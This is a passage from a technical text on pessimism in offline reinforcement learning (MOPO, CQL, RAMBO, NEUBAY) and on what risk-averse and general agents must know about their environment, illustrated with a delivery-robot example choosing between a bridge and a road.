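where $\hat B_h$ is the estimate, from the data, of the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, and $\Gamma_h$ is a bound on the likely error of that estimate. The algorithm also keeps the score within the range of possible returns. In a version for small environments, which *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) analyses, the penalty is proportional to H/√n for an episode of H steps and an action that appears n times in the data.

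Jin and colleagues note that this penalty is the bonus many online algorithms use to encourage exploration, with its sign flipped. An agent that added 20/√n instead of subtracting it would go straight to the side tracks. Both agents have to keep the same record of how little they know about each option.

The size of the penalty matters too. In simulations with episodes of 20, 30 and 50 steps, *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) found PEVI's penalty overly pessimistic. A smaller penalty that accounts for how much outcomes vary led to better policies, and its advantage grew with episode length.

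Another planning method, MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), applies the same idea to neural networks. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first fit a dynamics model to the dataset. They then replace the reward r with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Finally, they train a policy with a standard algorithm on short episodes that the model generates. If u is at least as large as the model's true error, and λ is large enough, no policy can have a higher return in the penalised model than in reality. A policy that does well in the penalised model is therefore certain to do at least that well in the real environment.

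This guarantee can require a very heavy penalty. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, Yu and colleagues' formula gives λ = γ/(1 − γ) = 99, so an error of 0.01 in the model's predicted probabilities would cancel almost all of the maximum reward for a step. In practice, they estimate u from the model's predicted variance, which isn't guaranteed to bound the model's error.

That choice also makes it harder to distinguish pessimism from aversion to chance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic, measured by how much several models trained on the same data disagree. But *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) classifies MOPO's own penalty as aleatoric, a kind that does not fade as data accumulates.

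In either case, the penalty does not change the dynamics model. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) follows the same order for real robots. It trains the world model on the offline data first, then computes penalised rewards for the transitions the model generates. If the model wrongly predicts a high-reward shortcut in a region without data, it will keep predicting it, but the penalty cancels the extra reward. On a fixed set of test situations, the model's prediction error is the same whether λ is 0 or 100. The penalty does change the policy and its value estimates, and someone who saw only the policy could not tell whether it avoids a region because the region is bad or because the data didn't cover it.

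### Values lowered during training

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, has no dynamics model. The agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action directly, by minimising

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where D is the dataset and y is the usual training target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Here α is the strength of the pessimism, not the CVaR level. The last term fits the values to the data. The first term pushes down whichever values are high, and the second pushes up the values of actions that appear in the data.

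In a problem with a single step, such as the choice between bridge and road, a little algebra gives the result of this training:

$$Q(a)=\hat r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{p(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\right),\qquad p(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average reward for action a in the data and μ(a) is the share of the data in which someone took it. Suppose the log is large enough for the averages to be exact, 5 for the bridge and 3 for the road, and α = 1. If the log is half bridge and half road, the robot values the bridge at 4.5 and the road at 3.5. If only 5 per cent of the log is bridge, it values the bridge at 1.8 and the road at 3.2, and takes the road.

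More data does not shrink CQL's penalty, because the formula uses the bridge's share of the log rather than the number of crossings. In a log of a million days, 5 per cent is 50,000 crossings, enough to estimate the slip rate to within 0.3 percentage points. A penalty of 20/√n, where n is the number of crossings, would lower the bridge's score by only 0.09. With α fixed at 1, CQL still lowers it from 5 to 1.8. The agent stores only this lowered value, so the designer would have to return to the dataset to learn that the bridge averages 5.

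Some other model-free methods are more extreme and consider only actions that appear in the dataset. Ni and colleagues prove that such an agent, though it has no explicit model, behaves exactly as if it had one in which every other action leads to a state with the lowest possible reward forever. This implied model is usually false. If the lowest possible reward is −1 and γ = 0.99, it gives every action missing from the data a value of −100.

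In CQL and these methods, pessimism degrades the agent's value estimates, which are part of its world model in the broad sense. The training objective makes them inaccurate by design.

### A dynamics model trained to be wrong

Pessimism can also enter the dynamics model itself. In RAMBO, which Rigter and colleagues published in 2022, the designer first fits a dynamics model to the data and then goes on training it as an opponent of the policy. The model's parameters φ move in the direction that reduces

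$$\lambda\,V^{\pi}_{\phi}-\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log P_{\phi}(s',r\mid s,a)\big]$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\phi}$ is the return that the current policy π would get in the model. The second term keeps the model's predictions close to the data, while the first rewards the model for predicting misfortune. Training alternates between the two sides, as the policy looks for actions that still do well and the model makes those actions look worse.

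Ni and colleagues describe the set of models open to such an opponent as all models m that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\mathrm{div}\big(m(s,a),\,m_D(s,a)\big)\big]\le\epsilon$$

where $m_D$ is the model that fits the data best and div measures the distance between two predictions. Because the limit applies to an average over the dataset, the opponent can distort a rare action much more than a common one. Let the distance be the amount of probability that the opponent moves, and let ε be 0.01. If the bridge makes up half of the log, the opponent can raise the slip rate from 10 to 12 per cent, which lowers the bridge's value from 5 to 4. If the bridge makes up 5 per cent, it can raise the slip rate to 30 per cent, and the bridge's value falls to −5. For a ferry that appears nowhere in the log, there is no limit at all, and the model may predict that it sinks on every trip.

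A model fitted only to the data may be just as wrong about the ferry, but its error could go in either direction. RAMBO's model errs towards predicting bad outcomes, most strongly for whatever actions the policy currently favours. Anyone who used this model as a general predictor would get a distorted picture of everything the data covers thinly. The designer can avoid this by keeping a copy of the model from before the adversarial training began.

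Dann and colleagues use adversarial training for the opposite purpose, to make the model more accurate. An adversarial policy looks for places where the model's predicted return differs most from the true return, and the model then trains on data from those places. In continuous-control experiments, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter most for planning. But the method requires new data from the real environment, which an offline learner cannot get.

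### Covering one good policy instead of all of them

Pessimism introduces these distortions, but it also requires much less of the data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) measure how well a dataset covers a policy π by $C_\pi$, the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π would visit that state and action to how often they appear in the data. If the bridge makes up 5 per cent of the robot's log, the policy of always crossing has a $C_\pi$ of 20.

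A learner that simply trusts its estimates needs good coverage of every policy it might choose, because a single overestimate can mislead it. For a pessimistic learner, Jiang and Xie show that with high probability

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi'}\,\log(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where J is the average return, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, π′ is any policy the designer would like to match, n is the number of transitions in the data and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The logarithm depends on the number of candidate value functions |F|, the number of candidate policies |Π| and the permitted chance of failure δ. Without pessimism, the same formula contains the largest C of any policy in place of $C_{\pi'}$.

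The difference can be very large. Suppose each episode consists of 20 choices between two actions, and every sequence of choices leads to a different place. There are then 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) possible paths. For any dataset, at least one policy has a C of a million or more. But if the data comes from one good policy, that policy has a C of 1, and a pessimistic learner can match its performance with a small dataset.

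The single-step case shows why. Let $R(a)$ be the true average reward of action a, and let $R^-(a)$ be a lower bound on it that the learner computes from the data. The learner picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound. If a* is the best action, then

$$R(a^*)-R(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a^*)-R^-(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a^*)-R^-(a^*)$$

The first step holds because the true reward is never below its bound, and the second because $\hat a$ has the highest bound. The learner therefore loses no more than the amount by which it underestimates the best action. Underestimating the other actions by any amount does not raise this limit, which is why the scores of −30 for the side tracks did no harm. Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for PEVI over many steps, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path of the best policy.

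This gain has limits. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) collects results on when offline learning is possible with a reasonable amount of data. Data that covers one good policy is enough if rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features and the data consists of complete episodes, but not if the only other assumption is that the learner's candidate functions include the true values of a single policy.

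Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts coverage that an agent builds by exploring with coverage inherited from whoever collected the data. An agent that explores before it has a goal can later plan for any reward. If an agent instead inherits the records of one good policy, it may learn to act well for the reward in those records, but it has no basis for predicting anything else, with or without pessimism. Its knowledge is narrow because of the dataset, and pessimism makes it possible to act well despite this.

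### A bandit with one arm that nobody tried

These guarantees compare the learner with policies that the data covers, so a much better policy could still lie outside the data. Ni and colleagues built a two-armed bandit to show what happens in that case. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. For arm 0, that probability is one half. The dataset contains only pulls of arm 0, so it has no information about arm 1. After training, the agent plays 100 rounds on a bandit in which arm 1 may be better or worse than arm 0.

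Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same data. The models' predictions were close for arm 0 but differed widely for arm 1, where the measured uncertainty was about ten times as large. A pessimistic agent plans with a reward reduced by λ times this uncertainty. Once the penalty on arm 1 exceeds the penalty on arm 0 by more than 0.5, arm 1 would score below arm 0 even if it always gave a reward. Testing arm 1 then can't be worthwhile under the reduced reward, so the agent pulls arm 0 in every round, however good arm 1 actually is.

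The alternative, a Bayesian agent with no penalty, treats each model in the ensemble as a possible world. It maximises its average return across these worlds, using a policy that depends on everything it has seen since the start of the run. Because arm 1 is good in some worlds and bad in others, the agent learns during training to try arm 1 and then stick with whichever arm does better.

The Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the pessimistic one when arm 1 was worse than arm 0, because it spent a few rounds testing arm 1, but far better when arm 1 was better. Suppose an agent pulls arm 1 ten times. If the arm never gives a reward, the agent loses 5 of the 50 rewards it could expect from arm 0. If the arm gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the agent stays with it, the agent collects about 90. Ni and colleagues also prove that, for some datasets as lopsided as this one, the best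 Bayesian policy beats the best worst-case policy by a definite margin.

The two agents learned from the same data, and the penalty left the information in the reward models intact. The models still showed that the answer about arm 1 was unknown and worth finding, but the penalty removed the reason to use that information. The penalty comes from the training data and stays fixed during deployment, so it cannot fade with experience as the delivery robot's pessimism did.

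The result also depends on what the agent is pessimistic about. Jiang and Xie contrast the worst-case return with the worst-case regret, which is the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned. Suppose the agent must commit in advance and has no idea how often arm 1 pays. An agent that maximises its worst-case return would choose arm 0, which guarantees 0.5 a round. But the regret could be as high as 0.5 for either arm, and choosing by coin toss limits it to 0.25. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret would therefore pull the untried arm half the time.

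### Planning without a penalty

Robots with many joints are harder than bandits, because an agent without a penalty will exploit errors in its model and its value estimates. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, limits both kinds of error without a penalty. It trains an ensemble of 100 world models on the dataset. For each imagined episode, it picks one of these models and a starting point from the data, then runs the model forward until the ensemble disagrees more than it does anywhere in the dataset. The policy trains on a mixture of imagined and real data and has a memory of the whole episode. NEUBAY still guards against model error, but it does so by ending imagined episodes where the model becomes unreliable, instead of penalizing the agent for going there.

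NEUBAY routinely imagines 64 to 512 steps ahead, while MOPO typically imagines one to five. MOPO then adds an estimate of all later rewards, which causes most of the overestimation. Ni and colleagues show that an error of size ε in this estimate contributes at most $\gamma^H\epsilon$ after H imagined steps. At γ = 0.99, up to 95 per cent of the error remains after 5 steps, 53 per cent after 64 and less than 1 per cent after 512. When Ni and colleagues made NEUBAY stop earlier, at a level of disagreement that a tenth of the dataset exceeds, its score fell almost to zero on 16 datasets because it severely overestimated its returns.

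Penalties may make up for a defect in the learning algorithm as well as for missing knowledge. Ni and colleagues describe earlier work by Sims and others, which found that methods with short imagined episodes badly overestimate values even when they plan with the true dynamics. Because the model then has no errors, the penalty is zero, and nothing holds down the values of states that the agent imagines reaching but never trains on.

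Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets of simulated robots that walk, manipulate objects or find their way through mazes. Its average score was lower than the best pessimistic method's on all four groups of tasks. On the twelve walking and hopping datasets of D4RL, a standard benchmark, it scored 80.1, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. MOPO scored 70.3, RAMBO 68.9 and CQL 61.6. In the mazes, NEUBAY scored 28.8, against 64.9 for the best model-based method. It achieved the highest average score so far on seven individual datasets, but the improvement was statistically significant on only three.

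The results depended strongly on the type of data:

| Type of data | Number of datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Pessimism still performs best on the last type, data from a fairly competent policy that seldom varied its behaviour. This fits the theory, since such data covers little beyond one good policy, and an agent that stays close to that policy does well. Low-quality data, such as data from a robot moving at random, contains no good policy to stay close to.

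The most useful experiment for the question of knowledge is one in which Ni and colleagues put the penalty back into NEUBAY and left everything else unchanged. They train the world models once for each run and reuse them when they adjust the agent, so the penalty affects only what the agent does with its model. The average scores were as follows, leaving out tasks on which the agent always failed:

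| Tasks | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and hopping (D4RL) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and hopping (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Pessimism can therefore reduce an agent's performance by a quarter or more without making its world model worse, so it would be a mistake to infer from the lower score that the agent knows less.

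Penalties produced some large gains that the averages don't show. With the right penalty, the score for a one-legged hopping robot rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on one dataset and from 24.5 to 48.2 on another. The second dataset was low-quality, and judging by the bandit example, a penalty would be expected to do harm there. Each dataset needed a different λ, and Ni and colleagues chose settings by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a learner that is truly offline. In the mazes, every penalty worsened performance, so NEUBAY's poor results there are not simply due to a lack of pessimism. Ni and colleagues attribute them to dynamics that are hard to model from narrow data and to rare rewards.

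Another comparison suggests that the bandit explains only part of NEUBAY's success. Without memory of earlier steps in the episode, the agent's average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL walking and hopping tasks but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on the NeoRL ones. Such an agent cannot test an option and then act on the result, so testing during deployment seems to matter little in these tasks. In the mazes, however, the score fell from 43.2 to 1.3.

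### When the agent starts to collect data again

Many designers train an agent offline and then let it continue learning in the real environment, a step known as fine-tuning. How easily they can remove the pessimism at this point depends on where it is. A designer who used a planning penalty can set λ to zero and plan again with the same model. After RAMBO, the designer can return to the model from before adversarial training. After CQL, there is no separate penalty to remove, so the agent starts fine-tuning with values that are too low.

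Low value estimates can make a good policy worse as soon as fine-tuning begins. Suppose offline training has pushed the robot's estimate for the road from 3 down to −7. Its estimates for the other routes are lower still, so it takes the road and does well. Early in fine-tuning, it occasionally tries a muddy track that is worth 0. The new data raises the track's estimate to about 0, above the road's −7, so the robot switches to the track. It recovers only after it tries the road again and corrects that estimate too. This looks like forgetting, but the robot ranked the routes correctly before fine-tuning and only the scale of its estimates was wrong.

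Mitsuhiko Nakamoto, Yuexiang Zhai and colleagues identified this problem in 2023 and proposed calibrated Q-learning, or Cal-QL, as a repair. It changes the part of CQL's objective that pushes values down, replacing Q(s, a) there with

$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)$$

where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the value of a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data, which the designer can estimate from the returns in the dataset. Once a value falls below this floor, the objective stops pushing it down. If the robot's log has an average return of 2.5, the estimate for the road stays near 2.5 or above, and a track worth 0 can no longer displace it. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of the 11 fine-tuning tasks in the study. It is still pessimistic about unfamiliar actions compared with familiar ones, but its values are on a realistic scale.

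Later work found that low values are not the only cause of such setbacks. Many fine-tuning methods keep training on the old dataset alongside the new experience. Zhiyuan Zhou, Andy Peng and colleagues found in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2025) that the old data mostly keeps the value estimates from diverging at the start, when new experience differs suddenly from what the agent trained on. Their agent first collects a few episodes with its existing policy, and can then learn quickly without the old dataset.

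How long pessimism should last after deployment depends on how long the agent will be in use. In bandits, Flore Sentenac and colleagues (2025) found that a pessimistic agent does well over a short period because it stays with options that the data covers, while an optimistic one loses time exploring. Over a long period, the optimistic agent finds the best option and overtakes it. Their algorithm starts pessimistic and becomes more optimistic over the rounds, and at any point it does nearly as well as the better of the two. Ni and colleagues see a parallel with their finding that pessimism can prevent an agent from adapting. NEUBAY adapts within a single episode through its memory, without further training, whereas some methods from 2023 adjust how pessimistic the agent is during deployment.

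## How much a risk-averse planner has to know

An agent's objective affects what it learns and also determines how much it needs to learn, so knowledge that is good enough for one objective can be too poor for another. For example, a risk-neutral delivery robot using a model in which every bridge crossing earns exactly 5 correctly chooses the bridge, but a robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 wrongly chooses it too.

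### Models that are right only about averages

No model of a complicated environment can be accurate about everything, so it makes sense to concentrate on whatever affects decisions. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turned this idea into a formal principle, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) developed it further. A model $\tilde m$ is proper value equivalent if

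$$V^{\pi}_{\tilde m}(s)=V^{\pi}(s)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and every state }s$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the true average return of policy π from state s, and $V^{\pi}_{\tilde m}(s)$ is the average return in the model. Such a model ranks all policies correctly by average return, so the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. It can be wrong about everything else, including whether the robot ever slips.

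Experiments also show that planning can work with a poor model. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), two models differed by a factor of 8.15 in mean squared prediction error, but planning with either earned statistically indistinguishable rewards. Training one model on 400 episodes instead of 25 cut its error by a factor of 3.4 but did not change the reward. The task may not have required an accurate model, so these results do not show that the models were value equivalent.

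### Why averages are not enough for CVaR

The one-state example of Kastner and colleagues, in which the model predicts a return of exactly 0 for every policy, also shows how much a risk-averse planner can lose. At each step the safe action gives 0, and the risky one gives 1 or −1 with equal chance. With γ = 0.5, the return from always taking the risky action is

$$\pm1\pm\tfrac12\pm\tfrac14\pm\cdots$$

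which is uniform on [−2, 2]. Its quantile function is $F^{-1}(u)=4u-2$, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha(4u-2)\,du=-2(1-\alpha)$$

The risky action's CVaR is −1 at α = 0.5 and −1.8 at α = 0.1. The safe action has a CVaR of 0 at any level, so every agent with α below 1 should choose it. The model is proper value equivalent, but it makes every policy look equally good, so an agent that plans with it may always take the risky action and lose 2(1 − α) in CVaR.

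Kastner and colleagues prove that this problem affects every objective that depends on more than the average. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns a risk measure ρ, which assigns a score to each distribution ν of the return Z. If planning for ρ in a proper value-equivalent model always gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment, then

$$\rho(\nu)=g\big(\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\nu}[Z]\big)$$

for some increasing function g. In other words, ρ must rank distributions by their averages alone.

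Proposition 3.2 gives the size of the loss for spectral risk measures, which weight the quantiles of the return by a function φ that never increases from worse returns to better ones. Suppose φ gives the best fraction ε of returns a weight of at most δ, and no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size. Then there is an environment with a proper value-equivalent model in which the planner loses, from every starting state, at least

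$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon\,\big(1-\delta(1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

CVaR gives no weight to the best 1 − α of returns, so ε = 1 − α, δ = 0 and the loss is at least $R_{\max}(1-\alpha)/(1-\gamma)$. In the one-state example, this is exactly 2(1 − α). The general formula cannot be right for measures very close to the average, because it gives a positive loss for the average itself (δ = 1), where a value-equivalent model causes none. The result still holds for CVaR, and the loss grows as α falls.

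### Matching the distribution of returns

Kastner and colleagues propose distribution equivalence as a remedy. It requires the model to reproduce the whole distribution of returns for every policy, $\eta^{\pi}_{\tilde m}=\eta^{\pi}$. They prove that planning in such a model is optimal for any risk measure. But describing a distribution can take infinitely many numbers, so no practical algorithm can match it exactly.

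Their practical version matches a chosen list of statistics $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_m$ of the return. Planning in the model is then optimal for any risk measure of the form

$$\rho(\nu)=\alpha_0+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\,\psi_i(\nu)$$

where the α's are fixed numbers. Value equivalence is the special case in which the only statistic is the mean. Adding the variance covers objectives that subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, but it does not cover CVaR. For example, the robot's bridge has a mean of 5 and a variance of 225. A model in which each crossing earns 20 or −10 with equal chance has the same mean and variance. At α = 0.8, the bridge's true CVaR is 3.75, so the robot should prefer it to the road's 3. In the model its CVaR is only 1.25, and the robot takes the road. The robot is now too cautious because its model has the wrong tail.

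Nevertheless, matching two statistics helped in experiments. In each of three small environments, Kastner and colleagues got better results when planning for CVaR at α = 0.5 with a model trained to match the averages of the return and of its square than with a value-equivalent model. They also added a model trained to match these two averages to an existing model-free algorithm for a simulated option-trading task. After 10,000 interactions, the resulting agent did significantly better than the original algorithm at every CVaR level below about 0.8, whereas an agent with a value-equivalent model did poorly at low levels.

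As Kastner and colleagues added irrelevant variables to the trading task, a conventional model, fitted to predict everything as accurately as possible, fell further behind. A risk-averse planner therefore needs accuracy about whatever determines its bad returns and gains little from extra accuracy in general.

*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) presents a method that does not require choosing the risk measure in advance. The agent learns an object that contains no rewards and can be combined with any deterministic reward function to give the full distribution of returns. A designer can then evaluate policies for new tasks and new risk measures without collecting more data.

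### Agents that can pursue many goals

A risk-neutral agent can also need a detailed model if it has many goals. Suppose one of the robot's tasks gives a reward of 1 for a slip and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the slip rate, so a model that gets the average right must contain the true slip rate. An agent that does well on enough different tasks has to know the probabilities that determine the average reward in each of them.

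Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem of this kind. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully and travel between any two, and the probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching the depot and then crossing the bridge, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. An observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

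$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer finds the robot's slip rate by giving it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: by crossing the bridge 100 times with at most k slips, or with more than k. The robot's first action commits it to one of the two. A competent robot picks the more likely one. As the observer raises k, the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near k = 10, which shows that its slip rate is about 10 per cent.

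For a slip rate of 10 per cent and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 4.2 percentage points if the agent is perfect and 6.0 if it succeeds half as often as a perfect agent. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, these limits fall to 0.42 and 0.6. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the chance of a slip were one in a thousand, the bound at 101 steps would be 0.45 percentage points, more than four times that chance. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not learn such transitions at all. These transitions may be the most important ones for a risk-averse agent.

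Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. If the robot's only goal is to avoid slipping on its next move, it takes the road whether the bridge's slip rate is 1 per cent or 90 per cent, so an observer couldn't learn the rate from its choice.

The experiments tested the method on agents trained on random trajectories in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ when the agents could handle deeper goals. The theorem shows only that the policy contains the information needed to recover a model, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

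### Hidden states and random choices

Three papers from 2026 extend the result to agents that cannot see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also covers agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could decide between every pair of options by coin toss, and its choices would reveal nothing about its world model.

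The extension to hidden states depends heavily on how the observer phrases the goals. The goals refer to the true state, even if the agent cannot see it, and have no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can move at random and still succeed as often as any agent could, and it may achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, because an agent that sees nothing could then be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden world.

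Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average across goals. The agent bets on whether an event will happen. Nayebi proves that choosing between "yes" and "no" need not reveal the probability, because an agent makes the same choice at 60 per cent as at 90. The observer can learn more by offering a bet on the event against lotteries with K different known chances of winning, much as varying the road's pay reveals where the delivery robot changes route. The mean squared error of the resulting estimate is at most

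$$2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average shortfall. With no shortfall and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points. Nayebi stresses that no theorem can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same visible state, a nearly optimal agent must have different memories when it reaches that state. If one action is good enough in both, the agent doesn't need to tell them apart. Yamin and colleagues also show that an observer can reconstruct local transition probabilities from the agent's memory, but only if the memory is good enough to estimate values for extra goals that test those probabilities.

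### Certifying one transition at a time

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent with a deterministic, memoryless policy cannot keep any fixed failure rate below 1 across all goals once the goals can be arbitrarily deep. They therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate δ on those goals is below one half, the error is at most

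$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P)$$

For a slip rate of 10 per cent, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.6 percentage points, compared with 4.3 from the formula of Richens and colleagues.

The agent no longer has to perform well elsewhere, but the guarantee covers only the certified transitions. For goals on which the agent performs badly, Lu and colleagues show how to construct a false model in which the same behaviour would look competent, so behaviour on those goals cannot identify the true model.

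The difference was clear in a maze with 625 states. The agent took near-optimal routes to fetch a key and open a door when these lay at certified transitions, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper lay at transitions that had failed certification. The certification procedure needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate, to check against the agent's choices. The low errors among certified transitions are therefore partly a result of the procedure itself, and the method is better suited to auditing an agent than to discovering facts about its environment.

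Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* about actions that reliably do what the agent intends. An agent that can combine these actions to complete long tasks must have an accurate model of their effects, but the theorem doesn't cover other actions. A partial model can also be more useful than a full one. In a task with three blocks, a planner that used a language model to predict only feasible actions found a reward after 2.75 search rounds on average, while a planner that considered every action found no reward in four rounds.

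### Whether the theorems apply to risk-averse agents

None of these theorems covers risk-averse agents. Yamin and colleagues assume that the agent maximises average discounted utility, and the others measure competence by the probability of achieving a goal. An agent may be excellent at optimising CVaR and still fall short of these standards.

For goals that simply succeed or fail, part of this gap is easy to fill. Count success as 1 and failure as 0. An option with success probability p then has a CVaR of

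$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right)$$

When the observer asks the robot to choose between at most k slips and more than k, one option always has a p of at least 0.5. If α is above 0.5, that option's CVaR is positive and rises with p, so the robot chooses as a risk-neutral robot would and reveals as much about the slip rate. With α = 0.2, the robot is indifferent unless one option has a p above 0.8, so its choices near the switching point may be arbitrary.

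Cifuentes's proof still works for such a robot with a small change. If it maximises CVaR perfectly on every one of these goals and α is at most 0.5, the error after n crossings is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{3n}+\frac1n$$

With a slip rate of 10 per cent and 100 crossings, the error in the estimate is 5.0 percentage points at α = 0.5 and 7.5 at α = 0.2. With 10,000 crossings, it falls to 0.6 at α = 0.2. Risk aversion makes the estimate less precise, but the error still shrinks as the goals get longer.

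This extension leaves out the severity of failure, which is the usual reason for making an agent risk-averse. Either option requires the robot to cross the bridge 100 times. If every slip also carried a penalty of 40, a cautious robot might not cross at all, and the observer would learn little about the slip rate.

### What follows for cautious agents

It seems reasonable to infer that an agent with a single reward function needs finer knowledge of how its returns vary if it is risk-averse. This is not a theorem in these papers, but it follows fairly directly from the results of Kastner and colleagues. The agent does not necessarily need more knowledge of every kind, however. Suppose a model predicts returns of −40 on a tenth of bridge crossings, 10 on another tenth and 100 on the rest. It gives the correct CVaR of −15 at α = 0.2, but puts the average at 77 instead of 5. A CVaR robot can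 use this model to choose correctly between the bridge and the road, but a risk-neutral robot could pay far too much to use the bridge.

Risk aversion also changes which environments an agent has to tell apart. Suppose the robot works in two towns that look the same at the fork, with slip rates of 1 and 10 per cent. A risk-neutral robot should cross the bridge in both, so it doesn't need to know which town it is in. A CVaR robot with α = 0.2 should cross only in the first, so it does need to know which town it is in. If the rates were 5 and 30 per cent, the risk-neutral robot would have to tell the towns apart, while the CVaR robot could take the road in both.

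In either case, the agent may fail to learn what its objective requires it to know. A CVaR agent that never learns about the tail of its returns will plan badly.

The other inference is that competence on a few safe routes does not guarantee an accurate model of the rest of the environment. If a robot only ever shows that it can use the road, the results of Lu and colleagues do not establish that its model of the bridge is accurate. The model may still be accurate, for instance because the robot learned about the bridge from old data, and Lu and colleagues make no claim about what an agent knows beyond the certified transitions. The same limit applies to what a risk-neutral robot knows about the road if it always crosses the bridge.

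## Exploring with one objective and acting on another

A delivery robot that ends up always taking the road can still have an accurate model of the bridge, because it can gather data with a different policy from the one it finally uses. A designer can let the robot explore with one objective, train it on everything it encounters and then choose the final policy by CVaR. The final policy is still risk-averse, but the CVaR objective no longer determines which data the robot collects. Many standard algorithms allow this because they store past experience and can evaluate one policy using data that another collected.

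### Agents that avoid what they are unsure about

Even agents with no aversion to risk can need a separate exploration policy. An actor-critic agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of each action. The actor tends to pick actions whose value the critic overestimates. Two widely used algorithms, SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3, therefore train two critics and use the lower of their estimates. This makes the agent pessimistic about actions on which it has little data, because the two estimates tend to differ most for those actions.

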